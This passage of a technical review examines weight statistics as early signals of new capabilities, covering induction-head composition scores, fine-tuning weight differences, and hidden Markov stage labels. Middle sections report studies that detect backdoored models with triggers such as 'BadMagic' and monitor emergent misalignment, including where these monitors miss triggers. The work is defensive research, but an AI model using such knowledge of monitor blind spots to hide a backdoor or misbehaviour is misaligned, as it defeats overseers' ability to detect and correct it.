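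The circuit works only if the later head reads the directions that the earlier head writes to, and this depends on the weights alone. One matrix, W_OV, turns what a head attends to into what it writes. Another, W_QK, determines where a head attends, by comparing activations at different positions. The composition score of two heads uses W_OV from the earlier one and W_QK from the later one:

score = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖).

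When the first head writes only along one axis, the score is 1 if the second head reads only along that axis and 0 if it reads only along a perpendicular one. Two random matrices of width 1,000 score about 0.03. Multiplying either matrix by 10 doesn't change the score, so it avoids the simplest form of the rescaling problem that Mason-Williams and colleagues describe.

*formalizing composition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the score to the AI company Anthropic and discusses its mathematical properties. The score can't exceed 1, because the norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms. Perfectly aligned heads can still score low. Two heads that use exactly the same 64 directions, all equally, score 1/√64, or 0.125. The score could therefore rise because the heads started using fewer directions, even if they were already perfectly aligned.

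Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, used two other scores computed from the weights alone. One of them, subspace matching, takes the span of the later head's ten strongest reading directions and the span of the earlier head's ten strongest writing directions, and finds the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one span and a direction in the other. This ignores how strongly the heads use each direction. Two unrelated sets in a 1,000-dimensional space would score roughly 0.2, and a single shared direction is enough for a score of 1.

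Their diagonal score is more specific. It measures how far the diagonal entries of W_QK W_OV stand above the rest:

z = (mean of diagonal entries − mean of all entries) / standard deviation of all entries.

A matrix with a strong, even diagonal maps each vector approximately to itself, so the later head attends to positions whose record matches the current word. A high composition score shows that the later head uses the earlier head's output, and a high diagonal score suggests that it uses that output to find a match.

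### When the scores rise

Song and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to continue repeated segments of 10 to 19 symbols, and tested it on longer segments with a different mix of symbols. Its errors on the longer segments dropped abruptly around step 2,000. Both scores jumped at the same time, so they could be used to confirm the new capability but not to predict it.

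With fewer than 740 different segments in the training data, the network failed to learn the copying rule within 20,000 steps, although it could memorize a small set of segments. These memorizing networks had very different attention patterns, so the circuit depended on the variety of the data as well as the task.

Scores based on attention patterns, which require running the model on inputs, give mixed results on timing. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) compares the heads of a small transformer at two steps. At step 120, before the loss dropped, no head had a noticeable score for attending to the previous item or for induction. By step 200, as the loss was dropping, the heads had clearly separated into these two roles. The scores could have risen a few dozen steps before the loss fell, and a comparison of only these two steps would miss it.

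Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, followed published checkpoints of the Pythia language models and several smaller models of their own. They fed each model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice and measured how much each attention head, during the repeat, attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. This score rose suddenly before the models got better at in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The test requires running the network, but the inputs can be random, so nobody has to collect examples of the capability.

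An earlier weights-only sign did appear in Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model, where the future induction heads began sharing directions well before the induction stage. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the simultaneous jump that Song and colleagues saw. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the circuit into five computations, including attending to the previous token, copying it and matching it later, and groups them into three interacting subcircuits. If the output depends on the product of three strengths, setting each to half strength gives only an eighth of the full effect. One connection can form long before the others, so we can't tell from its appearance when the capability emerges.

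### Finding the right heads in a larger model

Song and colleagues also tested their weight scores on pretrained models from GPT-2 upwards. Pairs of heads in the copying circuit scored much higher than random pairs. However, the researchers had first selected those heads by their attention patterns on repeated random text, so this doesn't show that the weight scores alone could have found them.

An unaided search of a model with 24 layers of 16 heads would cover 70,656 pairs of heads in different layers. If the scores of unrelated pairs followed a normal distribution, about two would score more than four standard deviations above average by chance. Restricting the search to certain layers is difficult because the right layers depend on the model. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), induction heads form in the last layer of small attention-only models, but mostly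 in the first half of models with 24 or 40 layers.

There is better evidence that the shared directions, once found, matter. Song and colleagues used the induction heads to estimate a common subspace, which had only 50 dimensions in GPT-2. Removing it from the attention calculation in a quarter of all heads severely reduced copying accuracy, while keeping only that subspace did little harm.

The same circuit can contribute to several capabilities, so its signature may not show which of them a model has. In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, removing 250 induction heads reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 59% to 1%, while removing 250 random heads reduced it only to 50%. Song and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning needs copying to reuse intermediate results. Detecting the induction circuit would therefore reveal something useful for mathematics, but not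 whether the model could do mathematics.

A signature can also fade as a model improves. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracked function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Many of these heads at first scored about as high on induction as the dedicated induction heads, but their induction scores gradually fell as their function-vector scores rose. The study found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. A falling induction score in one head may therefore mean that the head has changed roles while other heads continue to do induction.

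### Deriving a signature from the training data

Researchers found most of these signatures by reverse-engineering trained networks. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead try to predict the pattern from the training data before training begins.

For each first number x, the calculation uses a table of how often each second number occurs with each answer. In modular addition, this table is a matrix that shifts by x. Shifting by 3 and then by 5 gives the same result as shifting by 5 and then by 3, and matrices like these share a set of eigenvectors, the directions that each matrix only rescales. For shifts, the eigenvectors are the Fourier waves. The calculation therefore produces the right basis without anyone having to know in advance that the network will use angles. It works even though neither number alone predicts the answer, because the tables include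 both numbers.

The theory then describes how frequencies compete within a hidden unit while the weights are small. Each frequency has three strengths, two for the inputs and one for the output, and each grows in proportion to the product of the other two. If all three equal a and their phases are aligned, then

da/dt = Ca² − λa,

where C depends on the data and the activation function, and λ is the strength of weight decay. Without weight decay, this is the same kind of growth as in the simplified parity network. With it, a frequency grows only if it starts above λ/C. For C = 1 and λ = 0.095, a frequency that starts at 0.10 grows and one that starts at 0.09 dies out. So the data determine the possible frequencies, while the random starting weights decide which of them win.

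Wang and colleagues trained networks on 80% of the addition table, with a tenth of the training answers replaced by random ones. With suitable weight decay, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew concentrated on particular frequencies. They also report finding the predicted structure for XOR. But the neurons grew at the same time as accuracy improved, so knowing the pattern in advance did not provide an earlier warning.

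The method also requires someone to choose the task and know which statistics of its data matter, even though they don't need to know the circuit. This is easy for modular addition because its tables are small and share eigenvectors. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a full set of tables for two input tokens and one output token would have 125 trillion entries, and there is no reason to expect the tables to share eigenvectors.

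## Weight changes when a trained model is fine-tuned

After pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text, developers usually train it further on a smaller and more specific dataset. This is called fine-tuning, and it starts from a checkpoint that the developers have kept. Subtracting each matrix in that base checkpoint from its fine-tuned version gives the weight difference,

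ΔW = W_tuned − W_base.

The weight change from fine-tuning is drift measured from a model whose abilities are already known. Subtracting the base weights from the tuned weights removes what the two versions have in common, so a weak change becomes easier to see. Suppose a base matrix looks like random noise with a largest singular value of 2, and fine-tuning adds one pattern of strength 0.5. The pattern is below the BBP threshold of 1, so the tuned matrix has no outlier. If fine-tuning also adds noise a hundredth as large as the base weights, the largest singular value of that noise is 0.02. In the weight difference, the pattern is therefore 25 times stronger than the noise.

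Many developers leave the base weights frozen and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one:

ΔW = sBA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and s is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix and r = 1, the adapter has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. Its ΔW has a single nonzero singular value, with one input direction and one output direction. This makes the adapter easy to follow during training, but its low rank is a design choice and says nothing about how complicated the new behaviour is.

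### Reading behaviours from singular vectors

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the singular vectors of weight differences to look for behaviours that a model acquired in fine-tuning.

1. In each layer, they compute the weight difference for two matrices, the ones that write the results of the attention and feed-forward blocks. They keep the 20 strongest output directions of each.
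2. They run the tuned model on ordinary conversations and measure the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction. The lowest and highest values define a normal range.
3. They flag a new conversation if any token falls outside the normal range for any direction, and then widen the range to include it.

Only the first step of the method uses the weights alone. The method needs inputs, though not examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect, and it flags individual conversations instead of checkpoints.

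Most of the tests used models with backdoors. These models refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger, such as "BadMagic". Zhong and Raghunathan also tested models that other researchers had trained to forget a topic, to see whether the method would flag questions about that topic.

| Model | Conversations flagged when they should be | False positives on ordinary conversations |
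|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four trigger types | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA backdoor, any of three triggers | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, one trigger or a required pair | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, either of two triggers | 93% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors from reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
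| Trained to suppress harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

The headline detection range for backdoors, 93 to 100%, excludes one model with a rate of 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to two of the model's triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. They report a much better result after retraining the model with three rare phrases, but the improvement was mostly in earlier detection. The method flagged 53% of conversations before the model began to answer, up from 27%, but only 70% by the end of the answer. Common trigger words therefore explain little of the low detection rate, although the retrained model was also somewhat incoherent, which complicates the comparison.

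Zhong and Raghunathan also tested how much subtracting the base model's weights contributes, by applying the same method to the tuned matrices alone. The method had flagged at least 99% of triggered conversations in each of five models with backdoors from reinforcement learning. Without the subtraction, it flagged all of them in two models but only 45%, 43% and 7% in the other three, even with a false-positive rate of about 10%.

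### Flags before the backdoor was mature

Zhong and Raghunathan saved checkpoints every 100 steps for nine of the backdoored models. They report that the backdoors matured at roughly step 250. At step 100, their method already flagged every triggered prompt in six of the runs, and 71 to 84% of them in the other three, where either of two triggers could activate the backdoor.

An observer could not have used this apparent lead time of 150 steps without knowing the trigger, because the unusual activations at step 100 were a response to the trigger and could be found only by entering it. The 150-step figure is also imprecise, since Zhong and Raghunathan don't give the backdoors' success rate at each checkpoint. The signal also fluctuated. In one run, the share of prompts flagged fell from 84% at step 100 to 62% at step 200 before reaching 100%.

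Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method without a known target. They ran a million conversations through fine-tuned versions of three public models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and had another language model summarize the conversations that gave the most extreme values for each direction. The summaries mentioned refusals, step-by-step mathematics and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Emoji appeared in the summaries for 26 of Qwen's directions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. When the models were given 50 prompts that invited emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen ranked first on both measures, but the order of OLMo and Llama was reversed.

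An audit like this can find only behaviours that occur in the conversations. A backdoor would stay hidden unless one of the million conversations contained its trigger. The weights narrow the search to a few directions per matrix, but an observer still needs the right inputs to learn what a direction does.

### When an adapter changes direction

Researchers have also looked for sudden turns in the path an adapter's weights take during fine-tuning, mostly while studying emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad financial advice, begins giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

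The measure compares an adapter's vector v at step t with its values five steps earlier and later:

cosine similarity of (v_(t−5) − v_t) and (v_(t+5) − v_t).

A straight path gives a similarity of −1, a right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives 1. Noise moves the similarity towards zero even if the adapter keeps heading the same way. If each five-step movement combines a steady push of length p with independent random movement of length q, the similarity is about −p²/(p² + q²). This is −0.9 when the push is three times as long as the random movement, and −0.1 when it is a third as long. A rise towards zero can therefore mean that the push has weakened, even if its direction hasn't changed.

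Turner, Soligo and colleagues used a rank-one adapter in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, according to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026). Rao and colleagues repeated the rotation measurement on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, which they trained on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again.

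The similarity spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match changes in the rate of misaligned answers. The later phases had no such spike. The similarity also rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. A monitor that treated each peak as a behavioural change would have raised many false alarms.

The comparison with behaviour is flawed, however, because the spike comes from the rank-one adapter, while the misalignment rates that Rao and colleagues compare it with are labelled as coming from a rank-32 adapter. They also describe testing every 25th checkpoint, with checkpoints five steps apart. If this description is accurate, they tested once every 125 steps, which is too infrequent to date a change near step 200. This re-test doesn't resolve the two studies' disagreement about whether rotation marks the change in behaviour.

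The behaviour was sensitive to superficial features of the data, such as answer length. When the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to realign the model and protect it against the third phase. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, risky advice misaligned the model again.

A weight statistic can also change before misalignment appears because it responds to learning the fine-tuning task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) followed models as they learned to write insecure code. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Any statistic that responds to learning the task would have changed before misalignment in most of these runs, and presumably also in the runs that learned the task but never became misaligned.

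Directions with a known meaning seem to work better, at least when researchers can measure activations. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) chose seven activation directions related to alignment and tracked them while fine-tuning four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Across 468 checkpoints, their monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the others. They found that harmless fine-tuning could also move the activations a long way, so the size of the movement alone would have been a poor alarm. The pattern across the seven directions distinguished dangerous runs from harmless ones. They warn that the monitor may need recalibration for new training settings.

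### Weights that reinforcement learning seems to leave alone

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, it usually writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from a program that checks the answer.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6 to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. This suggested that changing a small part of the network could greatly improve performance.

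Much of this apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate of 0.000003, an optimizer like Adam needs roughly 20 steps in the same direction to change the stored value of a weight of that size, provided the training program accumulates the steps in a more precise copy. If the program applies them directly to the bfloat16 weights, rounding can erase all of them, as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also describes.

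*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that the gradients were dense and that the learning rate was the main influence on how many stored weights changed. Reinforcement learning needs low learning rates to stay stable, so most of its updates are too small to change the stored weights after rounding.

Mukherjee and colleagues instead emphasize the training data. About 90% of the weights stayed the same after supervised fine-tuning on answers generated by the model itself, compared with only about 7% after they used a preference-based method on unfamiliar data. The two explanations are compatible, because answers that already have a high probability under the model should produce small updates, which rounding hides.

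The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the rule used. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. For weights near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are closer together than that, so their rule can miss real changes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a rule that accounts for this spacing. They still found more unchanged weights after reinforcement learning (36 to 92%) than after supervised fine-tuning (0.6 to 19%), though the range was much wider than Mukherjee and colleagues had found. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports the same contrast using the older threshold. It also reports, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, that more weights change as training continues.

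### Which weights change

The locations of the changed weights might identify a new skill. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Training only the weights that had changed in an earlier run gave slightly better test scores than training all the weights.

They also report that the two resulting models were identical to within 0.0001 per weight. This is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because at a learning rate of 0.000001, Adam moves a weight by only about 0.0001 in 100 steps. After a short run, even the untuned model could be almost that close to the tuned ones.

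There is better evidence that the locations reflect the base model. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and training methods. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of weights changed in both divided by the number changed in either. In each type of matrix they examined in one layer, the overlap was 55 to 60%, compared with 37 to 47% by chance. They then rotated or rearranged parts of two layers in another model without changing its outputs. After training, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere.

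So a map of changed weights is more informative about the starting model than about what it learned. Training may not even require that particular subset. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) argues that training a random subset of the weights is enough for this kind of reinforcement learning, though sparser subsets needed higher learning rates to match full training.

### Learning with almost the same spectrum

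Zhu and colleagues also compared the singular values before and after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left them nearly unchanged and barely rotated the strongest singular directions, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. The comparison included two versions of a 14-billion-weight model that performed similarly on mathematics. Models trained to search the web, fix software and follow human preferences showed the same stability.

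How much an update changes the singular values depends on its direction. In a 2×2 matrix with 4 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, adding 0.1 to the 4 raises the largest singular value to 4.1. Adding 0.1 to one of the zeros raises it only to about 4.003, although both updates are the same size. Zhu and colleagues think reinforcement learning tends to produce updates of the second kind because the base model's structure steers them away from the directions with the largest singular values.

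Part of the effect may come from the size of the updates. No singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of ΔW, so any small enough update barely changes the spectrum, whatever its direction. Comparing supervised and reinforcement learning updates of equal size would separate the two explanations.

Rounding also complicates the evidence on direction. Zhu and colleagues found that visible changes were less common among the weights that contribute most to the strongest singular directions. Those weights tend to be large, and bfloat16 rounding hides bigger changes in large weights than in small ones. The pattern became stronger when they excluded small weights from this group, but rounding would also produce that result. Their training experiments are more convincing. Training only the weights in this group gave the worst results, while training about 70% of the model's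 weights, mostly outside this group, matched full training.

A stable spectrum rules out detectors that look for changes in the spectrum, but the weight difference can still contain a strong signal. In both versions of the small matrix, ΔW has a single nonzero singular value of 0.1. Zhong and Raghunathan used the weight difference to find nearly all the triggered conversations in their five models with backdoors from reinforcement learning. However, they subtracted the weights Llama 2 had before any fine-tuning, so the difference may also include changes from an earlier supervised phase.

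Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning updates had over 99% of the highest possible rank, but this does not rule out reading only a few directions. A 1,000 by 1,000 diagonal matrix, for example, can have full rank with 99.9% of its entries at zero, and a few of its directions may still account for nearly all of its effect. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that rank-one adapters can match full reinforcement learning, so changing one direction per matrix is sometimes enough.

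### New capabilities or easier use of old ones

Mason-Williams and colleagues found that networks can learn even when their singular values are frozen. Small, spectrum-preserving updates therefore don't establish that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities easier to use.

The way reinforcement learning works also supports this idea. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) analyses a simplified model that learns to backtrack from wrong turns. The update to each choice is proportional to how often the model reaches that point and how likely it already is to make that choice, so training can't reinforce a choice the model never makes.

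But making rare steps more reliable can produce a capability that looks new. Suppose a solution needs four independent steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It then solves one problem in 10,000. If fine-tuning raises each step to 90%, the model solves 66% of problems. If acquiring a capability means passing a performance threshold, the model has acquired one. But someone who sampled the base model 100,000 times would have found about ten correct solutions and could reasonably say that the capability was already there.

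The starting model also affects the results of supervised fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Some apparently new behaviour may therefore depend on structure that was present before fine-tuning, and subtracting the base weights removes that structure from the analysis.

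## Turning weight statistics into stage labels and alarms

Norms, spectra and drift can each be plotted as curves over training, and someone has to decide which bends matter. Researchers have tried to automate this decision in two ways. A hidden Markov model uses several statistics together to sort checkpoints into stages, while change detection looks for training steps where the weights before and after differ unusually. Either method could trigger an alarm for new capabilities, but so far researchers have mostly used them to describe finished runs.

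### Sorting checkpoints into hidden states

A hidden Markov model treats a series of measurements as coming from a process that moves between a few hidden states. Each state has its own typical measurements, and a table gives the probability of moving from one state to another at the next step. The Baum-Welch algorithm estimates the typical measurements and the probabilities from many such series. It doesn't label the states, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the network was doing in each one.

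Suppose a standardized weight norm averages 0 in an early state and −2 in a later one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. At each checkpoint, a network in the early state has a 1% chance of moving to the later one, and it never moves back. If a network was known to be in the early state at the last checkpoint and now has a norm of −1.5, that norm is 2.7 times as likely in the later state as in the early one. But moves are rare, so the probability that the network has moved is only 3%. If the norm stays at −1.5, the probability rises to 24% at the third such checkpoint and 71% at the fifth. A single odd checkpoint therefore has little effect on the model's estimate, but the model also takes several checkpoints to detect a real change.

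In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (2023), Hu, Chen and colleagues applied this method to neural network training. For each of their main tasks, they trained 40 networks with different random seeds and computed 14 statistics at every checkpoint. Nine of these, such as the norm, mean and variance, depend only on the values of the weights and biases. The other five, which include the largest singular value and the variance of the singular values, also depend on how the weights are arranged. Hu and colleagues chose the number of states with a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra states.

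Each statistic is a single number for the whole network, so a small circuit would barely affect any of them. The statistics also leave out the embedding matrix, where Nanda and colleagues found the Fourier frequencies that reveal modular addition.

### Different paths to the same solution

Hu and colleagues repeated the modular addition experiment of Nanda and colleagues and found six states. All the networks memorized their training data in the same starting state and reached a low loss in the same later state, but they took different paths between the two.

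The fastest path went directly from the starting state to the final state, and the average norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations. The slower paths first moved to a state whose norm was either 0.59 or 2.08 standard deviations below the starting state's. Hu and colleagues conclude that a "just-right" fall in the norm goes with the fastest generalization.

However, all three paths end in the same state, so the slower networks also finish with a norm about 1.68 below where they started. On the longest path, the average norm falls by 2.08, rises by 1.49 and then falls by 1.09. The intermediate value may therefore be the usual norm of a network that has generalized, rather than the cause of fast generalization. The experiment did not change the norm directly. Truong and colleagues did, and found that lower norms mostly shortened the delay.

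A rule based on a falling norm would also fail on image classification. Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. All 40 went through the same states in the same order, and their norms rose at every transition.

The number of paths depends on the training set-up as well as the task. When Hu and colleagues removed normalization and the connections that let activations skip layers, the path of the image classifiers split in two. Networks converged after about 3,530 steps on average on the faster branch and about 7,260 on the slower one. Adding normalization and using smaller batches left the modular addition networks with a single path through three states, and they converged about 30 times faster. They memorized in the first state and generalized in the last, so a state can coincide with a capability when the task has only one capability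 to learn.

Training runs can also split into different states with no visible effect on performance. In five runs of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, the average weight at first rose in some runs and fell in others. The state-labeling model assigned the two groups to different states, although their training loss fell at about the same rate and their average weights later converged.

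### Explaining convergence after the run has ended

Hu and colleagues then used the share of checkpoints each run spent in each state to explain when it converged. A linear regression explained 98% of the variance in convergence time on modular addition and 96% on sparse parity, but only 9% on CIFAR-100. They wrote that they were not forecasting convergence from earlier steps, so the percentages don't measure forecasting accuracy.

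The shares of time spent in each state are computed from the whole run, including the part after convergence, so they can reveal when the network generalized. Suppose every run lasts 20,000 steps and a network generalizes as it enters its last state. If a run spends 45% of its time in that state, it must have generalized at step 11,000. The regression would be perfect even if nothing in the early checkpoints distinguished fast runs from slow ones.

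Standardizing the statistics causes a similar problem. Hu and colleagues subtracted each statistic's average over up to the first 1,000 checkpoints of a run and divided by its standard deviation. Someone monitoring a run at checkpoint 50 can't calculate either number yet. They would have to take both from earlier runs or keep updating them, which could produce different states.

The usual method of labelling states, the Viterbi algorithm, also uses the whole series to find the most probable sequence of states, so a later checkpoint can change the label of an earlier one. A fair test of an alarm would label each checkpoint using only the measurements available at that time.

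### Five states in fifty language models

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, used the same approach on a much larger set of language models. They combined 45 new training runs with five existing ones, giving ten seeds for each of five model sizes. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and had 154 checkpoints. They used five states for every size, and most runs went through the states in order. The table gives the average step of each transition, leaving out two unusual runs of the largest model.

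| Weights | First transition | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410 million | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

Most of these transitions come too late to mark the formation of the best-known circuits. van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that induction heads form in these models at around step 1,000 and that several other circuits appear by step 5,000. Only the first transition comes close to that period. The researchers did not test for a link between the transitions and circuits, and they note that early transitions may happen too consistently across seeds for such a test to be informative. In the model with 160 million weights, for example, the first transition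 came at step 2,000 in every run, so an alarm simply set for that step would have worked as well as one based on weight measurements.

The transitions might share their timing because every run used the same learning rate schedule. Changing the schedule while keeping the data fixed would show whether the timing changes too.

The two unusual runs are the closest these studies come to a useful alarm, although the alarm would be for a failing run rather than a new capability. Both had sudden spikes in their loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. They were also the only runs that left the usual sequence of states, entering the third state too early and never moving from it to the fourth. This departure came long before their test scores fell.

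van der Wal and colleagues also tried to predict final accuracy from the time spent in each state. For the largest model, the regression accounted for 99% of the variance, but it had only ten runs, two of which were extreme. Five state counts that always add up to the same total contain four independent numbers. With ten runs, even four columns of random numbers would account for 44% of the variance on average. When van der Wal and colleagues used only the early part of each run, the prediction failed. It became reliable only after at least 120,000 steps, or 84% of training.

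### The same states with different data

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested whether the order of the training data affects the states. They trained models on the same text in random order and in three sorted orders, based on word frequency, the age at which people learn the words, and the variety of verbs. They then fitted one hidden Markov model to the runs with 14 million weights, using the same 14 statistics. Two standard criteria both selected five states.

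All four orders produced the same sequence of states, even though sorting changed the subject matter considerably. Sorting by word frequency, for instance, put more computer code early in training and more ordinary web pages late. The time models spent in each state did differ between orders.

The final models also had different abilities. On a grammar test involving phrases such as "at most three", the smallest model scored 62% after training in random order, but only 26 to 36% after training in the sorted orders. On a test of certain questions, however, sorting by verb variety raised its score from 42 to 55%. So nobody could have told from the sequence of states which of these abilities a model had acquired. The time spent in each state might help, but Elgaar and Amiri did not test this.

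### Recovering changes in the data from weights

Weights can still contain information about the data they were trained on. Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, divided a collection of Reddit posts into 35 successive periods and a collection of Yelp reviews into 56, then trained separate small networks on each period. The Reddit networks sorted posts by type of misinformation, and the Yelp networks predicted star ratings.

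The order of hidden units in a network is arbitrary, so Guan first matched similar units across networks. He then reduced each set of weights to three principal components, which kept only about 11% of the variance. To these he fitted a hidden Markov model that could move only forward in time. The model divided the Reddit data into 11 groups of neighbouring periods and the Yelp data into 15.

Networks did better on data from other periods in their own group than on data from outside it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference in score was 0.109 for Reddit and 0.018 for Yelp. But cutting each timeline into equal blocks gave differences of 0.104 and 0.017, so the weights added little. Part of the difference came from the periods being close together. When Guan compared pairs of periods that were equally far apart, the difference shrank to 0.027 and 0.006.

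The groups mostly followed changes in the mix of labels, which anyone with the data could count directly. After allowing for this mix and for distance in time, Guan still found an advantage on Reddit, but the evidence for Yelp was weak. One regression estimated the Yelp advantage at −0.0003, which Guan counts as support because shuffled groupings usually gave lower values.

The study also provides little evidence about monitoring a single training run. Each network was trained from scratch on data from only one period, whereas a checkpoint reflects all the data up to that point. If changes in the data are also visible in checkpoints, they could cause false alarms, because the data can change without the network gaining a new capability.

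### Comparing histograms of the weights

Change detection doesn't need a fixed number of states. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, counted how many of an attention layer's weights fell into each of 10,000 narrow bins. For each point in training, they averaged the histograms of the six checkpoints before it and the six after it. If p and q are the shares of weights in a given bin before and after, their measure of change is

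D = ½ Σ (p − q)² / (p + q),

where the sum runs over all the bins. D is 0 if the two histograms are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. A peak in D marks a step where the weights changed unusually fast.

This measure can't distinguish a new circuit from general growth. D is about 0.005 if normally distributed weights all grow by 10%, and also if 1% of the weights move to values that no weight had before while the rest stay the same. D stays at 0 if two weights swap places, even though the swap can change what the layer computes.

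Arnold and colleagues found a large change in a Pythia language model at the start of training. Later peaks appeared in different layers at roughly 20,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 80,000 steps. To see whether behaviour changed at the same times, they applied the same formula to the probabilities of the model's outputs on 27 prompts.

Using six checkpoints on each side, Arnold and colleagues found that the outputs also changed near step 80,000. When they compared single neighbouring checkpoints on seven very short prompts, they found peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. These peaks don't mark lasting new behaviour, because each time the outputs changed at one checkpoint and then went back to almost what they had been. The timing of the peaks seems to match the layers well, but Arnold and colleagues leave open whether the peaks are connected to the changes in the weights.

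The method also has a built-in delay. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, an observer has to wait about 6,000 steps to collect the later half of the comparison. A shorter window would reduce the wait but make the result more sensitive to a single odd checkpoint.

### Testing an alarm fairly

Researchers testing an alarm should write down two rules before they look at the test runs: a score and threshold that define acquisition, and the statistic, layer, any smoothing and trigger level that define the alarm. The alarm rule should also state how long before acquisition an alarm can come and still count as correct. Xu's onset rule for the commutator defect, for example, fixes the trigger but sets no such limit, so an alarm can count as a success however early it comes.

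Choosing the rule afterwards makes chance findings likely. If each of 14 independent statistics has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm during a run, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. A researcher who examines all 14 and reports the most impressive one could find an apparent warning in about half of the runs where nothing happened. The 14 statistics of Hu and colleagues are correlated, which lowers this figure but doesn't remove the problem.

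The test also needs runs in which the network never acquires the capability. If 90% of the test runs succeed, an alarm that always goes off will be right 90% of the time. The most useful failed runs have the same settings as the successful ones, unlike Xu's control runs, which had no weight decay.

Researchers should keep whole tasks out of the tuning data, because testing an alarm on new random seeds doesn't show that it works on new tasks. A threshold tuned on modular addition might work on every new seed of modular addition and still fail on image classification, where the norm moves in the opposite direction. Researchers should also never split the checkpoints of one run between tuning and testing, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical.

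Lead time is informative only when reported with misses and false alarms. Lowering a threshold usually makes an alarm go off earlier and more often, and an alarm that goes off at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead. Averaging lead time over only the runs where the alarm succeeded hides the misses. A simple baseline is an alarm that goes off at a fixed step chosen from the tuning runs, and measuring a weight statistic adds nothing unless it beats that baseline.

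### Five acquisitions in a thousand checkpoints

An alarm with low error rates can still be wrong most of the times it goes off, because acquisitions are rare. Suppose a network acquires a new capability at five of a run's 1,000 checkpoints, and the alarm detects 95% of acquisitions but also goes off at 5% of the other checkpoints. On average, it would go off correctly about five times and falsely about 50 times.

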